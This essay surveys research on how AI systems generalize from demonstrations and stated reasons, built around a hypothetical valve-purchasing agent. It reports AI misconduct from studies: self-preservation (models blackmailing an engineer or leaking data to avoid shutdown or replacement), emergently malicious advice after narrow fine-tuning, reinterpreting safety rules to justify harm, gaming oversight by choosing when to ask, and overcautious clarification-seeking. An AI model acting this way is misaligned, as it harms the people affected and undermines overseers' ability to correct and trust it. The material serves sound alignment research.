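Copying people's reasoning extends the range of cases an AI can handle, because records of that reasoning include people's first encounters with new kinds of cases. Courts have long applied old rules to new inventions. Hart mentions a case in which a court had to decide whether a stolen aeroplane was a "vehicle" under a federal law. A developer could train a model only on arguments from before such a question arose, then check whether it extended the rule in a way that people later accepted. A policy that only records what drivers and pilots did cannot be tested in a comparable way.

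Even so, the reasoning comes from a limited set of cases, and different ways of reasoning can agree on all of them. One manager may ask whether each order is fair to other buyers, while another asks whether all the company's orders together are fair. With a handful of negotiations, they reach the same conclusions and may write the same explanation. With 10,000, the first manager lets the company buy every valve and the second forbids it. This is the problem of policies A and B again, one level up. A developer could go up another level and copy how people notice and correct faults in their reasoning, but people have done that only in familiar cases too.

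A transcript of someone's reasoning may also leave out the most important part. Armstrong thinks people first notice that a situation is unusual, then work out which concepts matter, and only then weigh them up in words. He thinks language models are good at the weighing, but argues that people do most of the rest without conscious verbal thought, so transcripts can't be enough. He illustrates this with the story in which Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. Armstrong told Claude 5 Fable an altered version, in which Diogenes gripped a small, pale fellow who was too stupid to be human. The model replied that the fellow was clearly human and didn't mention that he might be a chicken.

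A commenter objected that the audience could see the chicken, whereas the model had only a few misleading words. The objection is reasonable, and one question put to one model doesn't establish much anyway. Armstrong proposes instead to explicitly build AI systems with the ability to extend values to new cases. He hasn't published the full method, and he concedes that it would probably make AI systems more capable in general, including those with bad goals.

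Imitative generalization addresses the case of the two managers more directly, because it puts a sample of the new questions to real people. If one of those questions is whether the agent may buy the whole valve market, somebody will have to answer it, and the model will learn the answer. But the company has to foresee the question to include it. The method's search for notes also creates the danger Dai describes, since a powerful search for whatever people find plausible may turn up notes that are merely persuasive.

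The people who answer will also partly make the norm that the agent then follows, which the managers never did. When the senior buyer rules on the triple-price plan, she, like Hart's judge ruling on roller skates, has no earlier verdict to report. Her rivals also have to live with the norm, so they might reasonably want a say.

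## Training language models on actions and on the reasons for them

Once the senior buyer has ruled on the triple-price plan, the company has to teach the agent her ruling. It could train the agent on her decisions alone, or on her decisions and her reasons for them. Developers of language models have tried both and tested the resulting models in situations the training examples didn't cover.

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. In *fine-tuning*, they train it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Fine-tuning on examples is behavioural cloning, but a pretrained model can already write in the voice of a careful accountant or a film villain, and this affects what it learns from a few thousand actions.

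### Actions as evidence about a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. On this view, each training example is evidence about the assistant's character. Training gives more weight to characters who would probably have responded as the example shows and less to the others, just as the Bayesian imitator reweights policies.

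Suppose the odds against the assistant being malicious start at a million to one. Each fine-tuning example shows the assistant slipping a security hole into a user's code, which a malicious programmer would do half the time and a well-meaning programmer 1% of the time. Each example therefore multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so after four examples the odds are about six to one that the assistant is malicious.

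If the user had asked for code with a security hole, perhaps to teach a class, a well-meaning programmer would have written it too, so the code would barely change the odds that the programmer is malicious. Marks and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on the same code with requests like this don't become broadly malicious. Researchers call this technique *inoculation prompting*.

The theory from Marks and colleagues predicts that training a model on a narrow set of actions will change its behaviour in unrelated situations, and that the change will depend on who would typically take those actions. But fine-tuning isn't exact Bayesian updating, and they don't know how much of a model's behaviour the theory explains.

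### Insecure code and old bird names

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code containing a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that training on data other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers didn't. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ideas, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting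 a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Its training data were all about cars, so they didn't constrain that answer.

Wang and colleagues got the same effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so they suspect the training draws on something already in the model. While reasoning about an answer, some of these models wrote that they were playing a character such as a "bad boy".

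They also looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o and found a pattern of activity they named the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the source of similar features in other models and kept finding stories about villains and domination. When they strengthened a single feature, up to 62% of an aligned model's answers became misaligned.

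In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned on secure code to test whether any narrow fine-tuning damages a model. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment out of 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
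|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code did some damage to the two Qwen models, but training on insecure code did much more to all four. Costa and Vicente think the change of character is only part of the explanation. When they had GPT-4o answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people, training on insecure code raised the share of answers at either end of the scale from 19% to 73%, and training on secure code raised it to 48%. The model seems to have become worse at playing any character with nuance, as well as more likely to play a bad one.

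The measurements are also noisy. In *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes AI failures in human terms, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues re-scored a fixed set of answers and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the scoring model's settings. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and counted about 5% of its answers as misaligned. A rate of 5% after training on bad advice would therefore be weak evidence that the advice caused misalignment. The rates in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) are well above that, at 26.8% after bad medical advice, 34.5% after financial and 27.3% after sports.

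Harmless training data can have equally strange effects. *The persona selection model* also describes later experiments by Betley and colleagues, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names could answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. For instance, it said that the US has 38 states, which was last true in 1889. Another model, trained to respond like the good Terminator from the second film, behaved like the evil one when told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set.

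A language model fine-tuned on actions generalizes to situations the examples don't cover, in a way that resembles guessing at the reasons for the actions. But the guess relies on associations from pretraining. The examples would also fit someone who uses old bird names because they collect old bird books, or someone who writes insecure code because they are in a hurry.

It is hard to teach a behaviour without the character behind it. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the better a model learns a persona, the further that persona spreads to other subjects, and that the relationship is regular, so adjusting the usual training settings generally can't limit the spread without also limiting the learning. Suppose the managers' records used to train the purchasing agent contain a lot of bluffing about rival offers. Fine-tuning a language model on them might select a ruthless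 negotiator, the kind of character who corners markets in novels, even if every one of those managers would have been appalled. However, Wang and colleagues reversed the effect of training on insecure code with about 200 harmless examples, so a bad character may be easy to replace once somebody notices it.

### The same cheeses, different values

If an innocent reason can change what a model learns from insecure code, developers could supply reasons on purpose. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) do this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with a *model specification*, a developer's written account of how its model should behave and why. They train the model to predict synthetic documents that discuss the specification. This stage, called *midtraining*, comes between pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations.

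There was already some evidence that training on documents alone can change a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had not been trained on any examples of Pangolin doing so.

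Li and colleagues' first experiment used conversations in which the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone could have these preferences because they favour things that are cheap and easy to get, because they favour American things, or because of how the cheeses taste. Li and colleagues wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by a liking for America. They midtrained a copy of Llama 3.1-8B on each, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations.

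The two models generalized differently. The first preferred more affordable options in art, transport and fashion, topics that never came up in the cheese conversations. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

This is the situation of the three purchasing norms, except that somebody has now told the learner which reason is the right one.

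Li and colleagues then tested the method in a more serious scenario, in which the model works as a company's email agent and discovers from the emails that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking the company's data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations with a user, without tools or emails. The specification explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

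| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone worked nearly as well as the two together. The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations the models needed. With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 did about as well as it did with 40 times as many demonstrations and no documents.

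However, the advantage can disappear with more demonstrations. When Li and colleagues increased the number from 1,250 to 80,000, Qwen3 models trained on demonstrations with written reasoning eventually did as well without the documents as with them. By then both versions took almost no harmful actions, so the test was too easy to show any difference between them. The models trained without the documents were still given reasons, because their demonstrations included the assistant's reasoning about how to behave, so the result doesn't show that enough actions can replace reasons.

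### Judgement or rules

Anthropic's constitution prefers judgement to strict rules. Li and colleagues trace some of the differences between it and OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, to a disagreement about which approach generalizes better.

Advocates of judgement argue that a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do in a case the rule doesn't address. This applies Fuller's argument about the park to software. Advocates of rules argue that a longer, more explicit list covers more cases, and that values may be too vague to constrain a model in an unfamiliar case. Clear rules are also easier to test. For instance, OpenAI checks its models with prompts that target particular clauses of the Model Spec.

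Until recently, people had argued about this mostly on philosophical grounds. Li and colleagues tested it with three specifications that shared the same five core rules, using the same amount of training data for each. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many sub-rules and was as long as the second.

Both additions reduced harmful actions in the email test. They differed more in how often the models misused their own rules, by reinterpreting a safety policy so that it justified doing harm:

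| Specification | Misuse of rules, Qwen2.5 | Misuse of rules, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with sub-rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

This modestly supports explaining the rules. It doesn't show that a developer could drop the rules, since the specification with reasons kept all five. The tests also have fairly obvious answers, and few people would struggle to say whether an email agent should endanger an employee to avoid replacement. The valve market is harder because someone who understood the reason for leaving rivals some supply might still be unsure about the triple-price plan. Tests with clear answers can't show whether a model with good reasons would extend them to less clear cases as people would wish.

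### Attempts to repeat the results

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, re-ran the email test on the models Li and colleagues released. They measured harmful action rates of 3.3% for Qwen2.5 and 10.7% for Qwen3, close to the published 5% and 7%. But demonstrations with reasoning had lowered Qwen3's rate to 14% without any documents, so the documents added little for that model.

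The cheese result was less reliable. Baines and colleagues repeated it on six models and asked whether the documents changed what the models learned from the cheese conversations, as opposed to just making them more pro-American or more fond of cheap things in general. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, they calculated

[T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

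The first bracket is the effect of the documents when the cheese conversations follow, and the second is their effect when they don't. If the documents explain the cheese preferences, the difference should be positive. Of the 12 results from six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. On Llama, the documents about America worked but those about affordability didn't. The replication is approximate, because Baines and colleagues couldn't obtain all of the original data and trained each version only once. Still, it suggests that the effect is small and inconsistent in models of this size.

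Baines and colleagues ran their main experiments in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They midtrained the model on one of two sets of documents. One set described clerks who follow a charter that gives priority to qualified crews with fewer voyages that year and never mentions price. The other described clerks who pick the cheapest crew. The researchers then trained the model on 8,192 assignments where both policies led to the same choice, and tested it on assignments where the policies led to different choices.

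With 190 million tokens of documents, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one that had read about profit picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After that change, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model picked the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

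In the email test, too, conflicting examples made harmful actions much more common. When 2% of the demonstrations contradicted the specification, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%, and at 20% it returned to its level before any of this training. The documents still helped, since without them the rate was 65% with 2% conflicting demonstrations.

These results make some sense if examples are evidence about a character. An assignment that fits both motives doesn't change the odds between them, so the documents determine which is more likely. Each assignment that fits only one motive does shift the odds, and 164 of them are a lot of evidence. Real records usually contain some examples of this second kind. If 2% of the company's records show a buyer leaving a rival short to make a profit, those records might outweigh everything the company had written about fairness.

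Talking with the altered charter model wouldn't have revealed the problem, since it recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before. In another version, the researchers let a model reason before choosing and trained it by reinforcement learning. In its reasoning, the model sometimes quoted phrases from the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules that it had read about in documents but never seen in the fine-tuning examples. The charter had seven clauses on how to choose a crew, and the examples demonstrated five. GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion parameters, followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version that hadn't read the documents. A smaller model followed them 37% of the time, compared with 26%. The benefit shrank further when the researchers removed the worked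 examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only general descriptions.

Fine-tuning could even weaken what a model had learned from the documents. In an experiment with a made-up programming language called Python 4, GLM-4.5-Air used four rules about 75% of the time after training on documents that described them. After fine-tuning on 1,024 examples that demonstrated only four other rules, it used the original four about 50% of the time. For a smaller model, the figure fell from 48% to 9%.

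Baines and colleagues note that most of their results come from a single training run and a simple fictional setting, and that developers may have better methods than the published ones. Still, the failures occurred with rules that nobody had demonstrated, where the method was meant to help most.

### Teaching Claude why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tackled similar behaviour in its own models. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers measured misconduct in three kinds of scenario, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

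They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant in similar scenarios refusing to do anything unethical. This barely helped, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Next they gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the example responses, such as to be transparent and respect human decisions, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant still did the right thing in every example, but it now discussed its ethical reasons more often.

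| Training examples | Amount | Average misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Refusals | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant helps them think it through. The assistant has no tools and nothing of its own at stake, so these conversations are quite unlike the test. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that was close to the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude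 Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios.

How the researchers wrote the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, misconduct was 19%, almost as high as with no training, which shows that sensible-looking advice isn't enough. But the rewriting may have improved the responses in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

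Kutasov and colleagues think the misconduct arose because Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, with no examples of a model using tools on its own. They suggest that where a model has had little relevant safety training, it falls back on what it learned in pretraining. It then treats the test as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go, which is often badly when an AI faces shutdown. The prior determines the behavior, as it does for the idealized imitator in s*, but here the prior comes partly from science fiction.

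Misconduct was considerably higher when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if the safety training had mainly affected how the model plays that character. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, though the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger set of stories, together with documents about the constitution, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the documents' benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also describes earlier work in which language models resisted further training and reverted to tendencies from pretraining.

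The hypothesis is plausible, but Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure what makes the stories work, and they acknowledge that any stories about kind AIs might work. They caution that Claude Opus 4.5's score of zero applies only to the scenarios they tested. Some unintended tendencies are subtler than blackmail. In an interview with Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans described asking Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates to users who mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not to those who mentioned Google or OpenAI.

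### Other developers' experience

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar attempt with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers took a list of desirable traits and produced documents about Gemini having them and conversations in which it displayed them. Each conversation was a single exchange about difficult advice. The tests included a role-played patient trying to get Gemini to endorse a delusion, and office tasks in which breaking a rule would help it meet its targets.

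Fine-tuning on the conversations helped in all four tests, and midtraining on the documents helped in most of them. Midtraining was much harder to get right. The team spent weeks on it without a positive result, and its early models could list the traits when asked but didn't reliably act on them. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that their models' recall of the constitution went along with better behaviour.

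To teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request is unclear, the researchers collected example conversations in which it did so. Asking was reasonable in each one, but the model learned to ask for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?" The examples included only unclear requests, so always asking fitted them as well as asking only when a request was unclear. The document that worked best also explained how to balance the traits against each other and when not to follow them, though the team didn't test whether that was why it worked best.

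OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a largely negative result. The researchers midtrained a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs facing a choice between good and bad behaviour. One version of the model was trained on documents in which the AIs chose well, and another on documents in which they chose badly. After further training on mathematics and coding, the two versions behaved about equally well in most conversations. In tests where the model acted as an agent, neither differed clearly from a model trained without such documents. On one benchmark, the version trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better.

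OpenAI's result casts doubt on whether stories about well-behaved AIs are enough, but it doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's. OpenAI's documents were about AIs in general, not the principles of a particular model, and OpenAI deliberately included no safety examples in later training. Anthropic got its best results by combining documents with demonstrations of good behaviour.

Reinforcement learning, like training on documents, can produce good behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in fields outside the training, and these persisted when they pressured the model to misbehave. This shows that a developer needn't write the reasons out for the model, although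 someone still had to decide which traits were beneficial and how to reward them.

### Where the reasons came from

Reasons often help a model generalize, though less dependably than the best results suggest. But in all of these experiments, the developers supplied the reasons. Li and colleagues decided whether the cheese preferences were about affordability or America, and the model could not have learned which from the cheese conversations alone. Language models wrote most of the documents and conversations, but they worked from a specification, constitution or list of traits that a developer had given them.

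Models trained only on actions still behaved as if they had inferred some explanation for them. Models trained on insecure code often acted maliciously, and models trained on old bird names acted as if they were in the nineteenth century. These explanations are reasonable guesses about the sort of person who would write such code or use such names, but nothing made them match the actual reasons of whoever supplied the examples.

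The company could use the same methods for its purchasing agent. It could write documents that describe buyers who make sure rivals can still get valves, and that explain why this matters. It could add conversations in which the agent advises a trader tempted to corner a market. The agent might then behave well in its 10,000 negotiations, even though no manager ever had that many. With different documents, the same purchasing records might produce an agent that only avoids the regulator's notice. Because the records are consistent with either agent, the company would have to choose between them before training began.

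## Whether safe generalization requires learning human values

The company can train its agent on reasons as well as actions, but its records fit several reasons, and somebody has to choose between them. That choice seems to depend on what people care about. If so, perhaps nobody can make an AI system safe in new situations without learning human values. The argument has four premises:

1. Capable agents will meet uncovered situations.
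2. Copied actions give no guidance there.
3. Guidance must therefore come from a hypothesis about what produced the actions.
4. Choosing the right hypothesis requires knowing what people value.

This can be called "the collapse argument" because, if it works, imitation and norm inference both collapse into value learning as soon as the agent enters an unfamiliar situation. The argument looks persuasive in s*, where the agent could buy every valve on the market. The agent can't learn from the managers' actions whether to do this, and at least three norms explain why the managers never did. Knowing whether people care about rivals getting valves would help the agent choose among those norms.

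### Keeping the agent on familiar ground

One way to resist the argument is to make sure the agent never meets a situation its training didn't cover. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this is hopeless for a sufficiently capable system. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because it would have options that no person or AI ever had. They compare this to how almost everything people eat today would be an extreme option by their ancestors' standards.

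Carlsmith considers this plausible but not inevitable. Developers could make a system more capable only while it has no dangerous options, then test it at its new level before giving it more important work. They could also keep training it on the tasks it actually does. In the extreme case, people check a random sample of its work, and dangerous opportunities come up only in the rest. The system couldn't tell which work would be checked, so the dangerous cases wouldn't be unfamiliar to it.

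That would suit ordinary valve orders. But if the company checks a random 1% of the agent's decisions, and the opportunity to buy the whole market comes up once, there is a 99% chance that nobody checks that decision.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that safe tests can reveal how a system will behave once it has real power. In *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints parts of their supplement, they imagine testing whether a co-worker would make a good dictator by first making him mock dictator of a town. The townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away, so the test doesn't show what he would do with an army. Carlsmith accepts that having dangerous options must make a system's situation somewhat different, but he doesn't think the difference has to be large.

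A simpler option is for the company to limit the agent to five negotiations at a time and a manager's budget. This gives up most of the benefit of having the agent, but it makes s* much less likely.

Even this requires a decision about what counts as familiar. The agent also answers emails within a second, at three in the morning, which no manager did. Nothing the agent does is familiar by a strict standard, while even buying the whole market is familiar by a loose one, because it consists of 10,000 ordinary purchases. The company would probably limit the agent's budget but not its typing speed, because large purchases can hurt people and quick replies mostly don't. This is a small judgement about what people care about, and the company can make it itself, but it can also get it wrong. For example, if it runs 2,000 copies of the limited agent, each copy does only familiar things, but together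 they run 10,000 negotiations.

An agent may also have a reason to change its own situation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) considers an agent with a different reward for each context, where a context might be a user's instruction. If the agent adds up its rewards across contexts, it will prefer the contexts with higher rewards. Suppose the purchasing agent gets a reward of 10 for an easy order and 2 for a hard one. It then has a reason to persuade managers to place only easy orders.

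Their remedy is an agent that ranks outcomes only within a fixed schedule of contexts. It can rank two ways of filling the hard order, but it has no preference between a day of hard orders and a day of easy ones, so it has no reason to steer the managers towards either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it's unclear how to build this into a large system.

### Getting guidance from a person

The premise is correct that records of human actions alone give no guidance for new situations. A clone built on a language model, such as Centaur, can still behave sensibly in many of them, probably because the language model was trained on what people have written about their reasons. This supports the next premise, that guidance comes from a hypothesis about what produced the actions, if that hypothesis can be implicit.

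A comment under *What is narrow value learning?* describes how inferring people's goals can help even with familiar tasks. In a purchasing version of the example, managers settle half their orders by email and the other half in phone calls that the agent can't imitate. An agent that clones their behavior emails half the time and produces a garbled call the other half. An agent that infers what the managers were trying to achieve always emails, because emailing works.

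However, the agent doesn't always have to pick the right hypothesis about the demonstrator, because it can stop and ask. The pessimistic imitator does this whenever its credible hypotheses disagree. The third premise is therefore false as stated. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the researcher Max Harms goes further, arguing that the only safe design is a system that has no values of its own and defers entirely to its operators.

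Christiano's *approval-directed agent*, which *Superintelligence 21* describes, looks similar but works differently. It estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Nobody has to give it a goal, but because it predicts Hugh's approval instead of asking for it, in s* it would need a hypothesis about what Hugh cares about.

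The agent has to choose what to ask about, because reviewing all 10,000 of its purchases at a minute each would take the senior buyer about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. A rule to ask about any order over $50,000 is easy to write down, but it misses 10,000 small orders that add up to the whole market. A rule to ask whenever people might object covers that case, but the agent then has to predict what people would object to.

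Stopping isn't always harmless either. A robot that stops in a doorway blocks it. If the purchasing agent stops while a hospital is waiting for valves, the hospital may run out. Deciding where an agent can safely stop takes some knowledge of what people need.

The questions an agent asks might reveal whether it shares its operator's goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, borrow this idea from an economic model in which education signals ability because able workers find it easier to get. An agent loses more by being overruled if its goals differ from its operator's, so a willingness to ask could be a sign that their goals match. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an agent could exploit this by asking often about decisions where it expects agreement and never about the others. An operator would therefore need to look at what the agent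 asks about as well as how often it asks.

If the agent asks, a person makes the judgement about values, which is an advantage in s*. But the agent still has to recognize that it should ask before buying the whole market.

### Are norms enough?

Even if an agent must sometimes choose between hypotheses, it may not need to know everything people value. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2019 that learning norms is plausibly enough to avoid catastrophe. He divides value learning into learning what to do and learning what *not* to do. He argues that ordinary AI research will keep making progress on what to do, but that catastrophes happen when a system doesn't know what not to do, which is mostly what norms cover.

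In Shah's proposal, people stay in charge of where the world is going and use AI systems as tools. The systems needn't be perfect, as long as they don't cause so much damage that people can no longer build better ones. If people eventually want an AI to act on their values without supervision, they can first take time to work out what those values are.

Shah also thinks norms are easier to learn than the whole of human values. People don't know their own values very well, but even children learn not to litter or take other people's things. Researchers can test a system on the many norms that people already follow. Shah doesn't claim that learning norms is easier than other approaches, such as making a system accept correction.

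The state of the world provides some of the evidence for norms. A clean carpet suggests that people don't walk on it in muddy shoes, and an unbroken vase suggests that people avoid knocking it over. Shah and his colleagues have used a variant of inverse reinforcement learning to draw conclusions like these. The method is less informative about the valve market, because the fact that nobody has ever bought up the market may only show that nobody could.

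Shah acknowledges that powerful AI could change technology quickly, and that norms would have to change with it. Norms also tend to rely on the limits of human ability. In a discussion of his proposal, one commenter imagined a society that lets people say whatever they like and encourages them to be interesting. This works well among people, who can mostly manage to be at least somewhat interesting. An AI could follow the same norm by producing a string of words that hijacks the listener's brain and makes them maximally interested.

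Another difficulty is that forbidding one plan usually leaves similar plans allowed. Suppose the company forbids its agent to buy more than 5% of any market. The agent could instead ask all 10,000 sellers to reserve their valves for ten days while it decides. Nobody else could then buy a valve, even though the agent had bought none. If the company forbids that too, the agent could pay the sellers to close for two weeks.

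Shah said it was too early to know how serious this problem is. He thought agents with fixed norms would very likely find such loopholes, but that the approach might work if the norms changed as fast as the world does. Gillian Hadfield similarly argues in *Alignment is social* that AI systems should adapt as people's norms change, and that static documents such as constitutions aren't enough. Even when norms can change, someone has to notice that reserving the valves has the same bad effect as buying them. That is hard without knowing what the 5% limit was for, so the fourth premise is still partly right.

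### Contracts that don't mention the vase

People deal with this problem whenever they sign a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably don't intend the promise to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop, even though it sounds complete. Nobody can list everything that might happen, and it would cost too much to try. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the rewards developers write for AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. *Societal and technological progress* calls the difference between what people want and what they can encode the "specification gap", and says some of it will always remain.

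Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it moves across a room, and someone puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't account for the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker will walk around the vase even if her contract doesn't mention it. She knows that the contract has implied terms, and that if she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job, or feel ashamed.

Telling the robot to change as little as possible doesn't solve the problem. The boxes may contain equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it will hurt their chances of recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want robots that can work out which actions the community around them would judge to be wrong, and count that judgement against those actions, rather than robots with a particular community's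 norms built in.

They consider learning norms a different research problem from learning preferences, because norms belong to groups. Someone may "prefer" to walk around a vase only because she predicts how others would react if she broke it.

It matters that the agent wants to avoid the negative judgement itself and not only the punishment. An agent that only wanted to escape punishment would learn to avoid the regulator's notice, and avoiding notice is one of the three norms that fit the purchasing records. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the ability they describe to Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", through whose eyes people look at their own conduct.

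With this approach, the purchasing agent can check whether people in the valve trade would think it wrong to buy every valve, which is more useful than checking what the managers did. If the trade has no settled view, the agent can consult a lawyer or wait for a court to rule, as people do with an ambiguous contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether robots will need special institutions for this. Communities can also approve of terrible things, so even when the trade has a settled view, the agent would only be as good as the norms around it.

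They argue that reading norms is *necessary* for aligning AI with human values. Shah argues that following norms is plausibly *sufficient* to avoid catastrophe, and both claims could be true.

### Norms for a particular job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system that does one job should follow the norms appropriate to that job, and that a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. In their view, neither has to satisfy all of someone's preferences or learn all of human morality.

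They think developers already do something like this. When people rate a chatbot's answers during training, they usually judge how well an answer follows the instructions or avoids harm. That is a judgment of whether the answer is good *of its kind*, not whether it would make the rater's own life better. The ratings are therefore evidence about a standard, although developers often call them preferences.

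For Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant doesn't assume that what someone wants in one context carries over to another. It respects the person's values, leaves hard choices to them, and may refuse to harm others on their behalf. If people disagree about the standards, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want them to negotiate instead of adding up everyone's preferences. For example, most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the copyright owners might reasonably have a veto. In the valve market, rivals and hospitals would have a similar claim to be heard.

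Role norms give a direct answer in s*. A purchasing manager's job is to get the company the parts it needs. The company needs 400 valves, so an agent that buys 100,000 and resells them is no longer doing that job. The agent can recognize this without knowing why cornering a market is bad. The boundary isn't always so clear, since buying a few spare valves is part of the job and selling surplus stock may be too. Somebody has to decide how many spares are too many, a decision that managers with small budgets never had to make.

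### Rejecting only the terrible options

Carlsmith challenges the fourth premise from another direction. In a November 2025 essay on whether safe AI systems need human-like motives, he argues that their motives don't need to be exactly right. An AI that will shape the whole future without accepting correction may need nearly perfect values, but he wants developers to build systems that follow instructions safely instead. Such a system needs to reject what he calls *rogue* options, such as resisting shutdown or taking over the world, only in the situations it actually encounters.

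In one of his examples, an AI cares about honesty and another cares about "schmonesty". Both concepts led to honest behaviour in training, but they differ in some other cases. The second AI isn't necessarily dangerous, since two honest people can also disagree about unusual cases. If every hypothesis that fits the training data rules out the terrible options, nobody has to find out which hypothesis is right.

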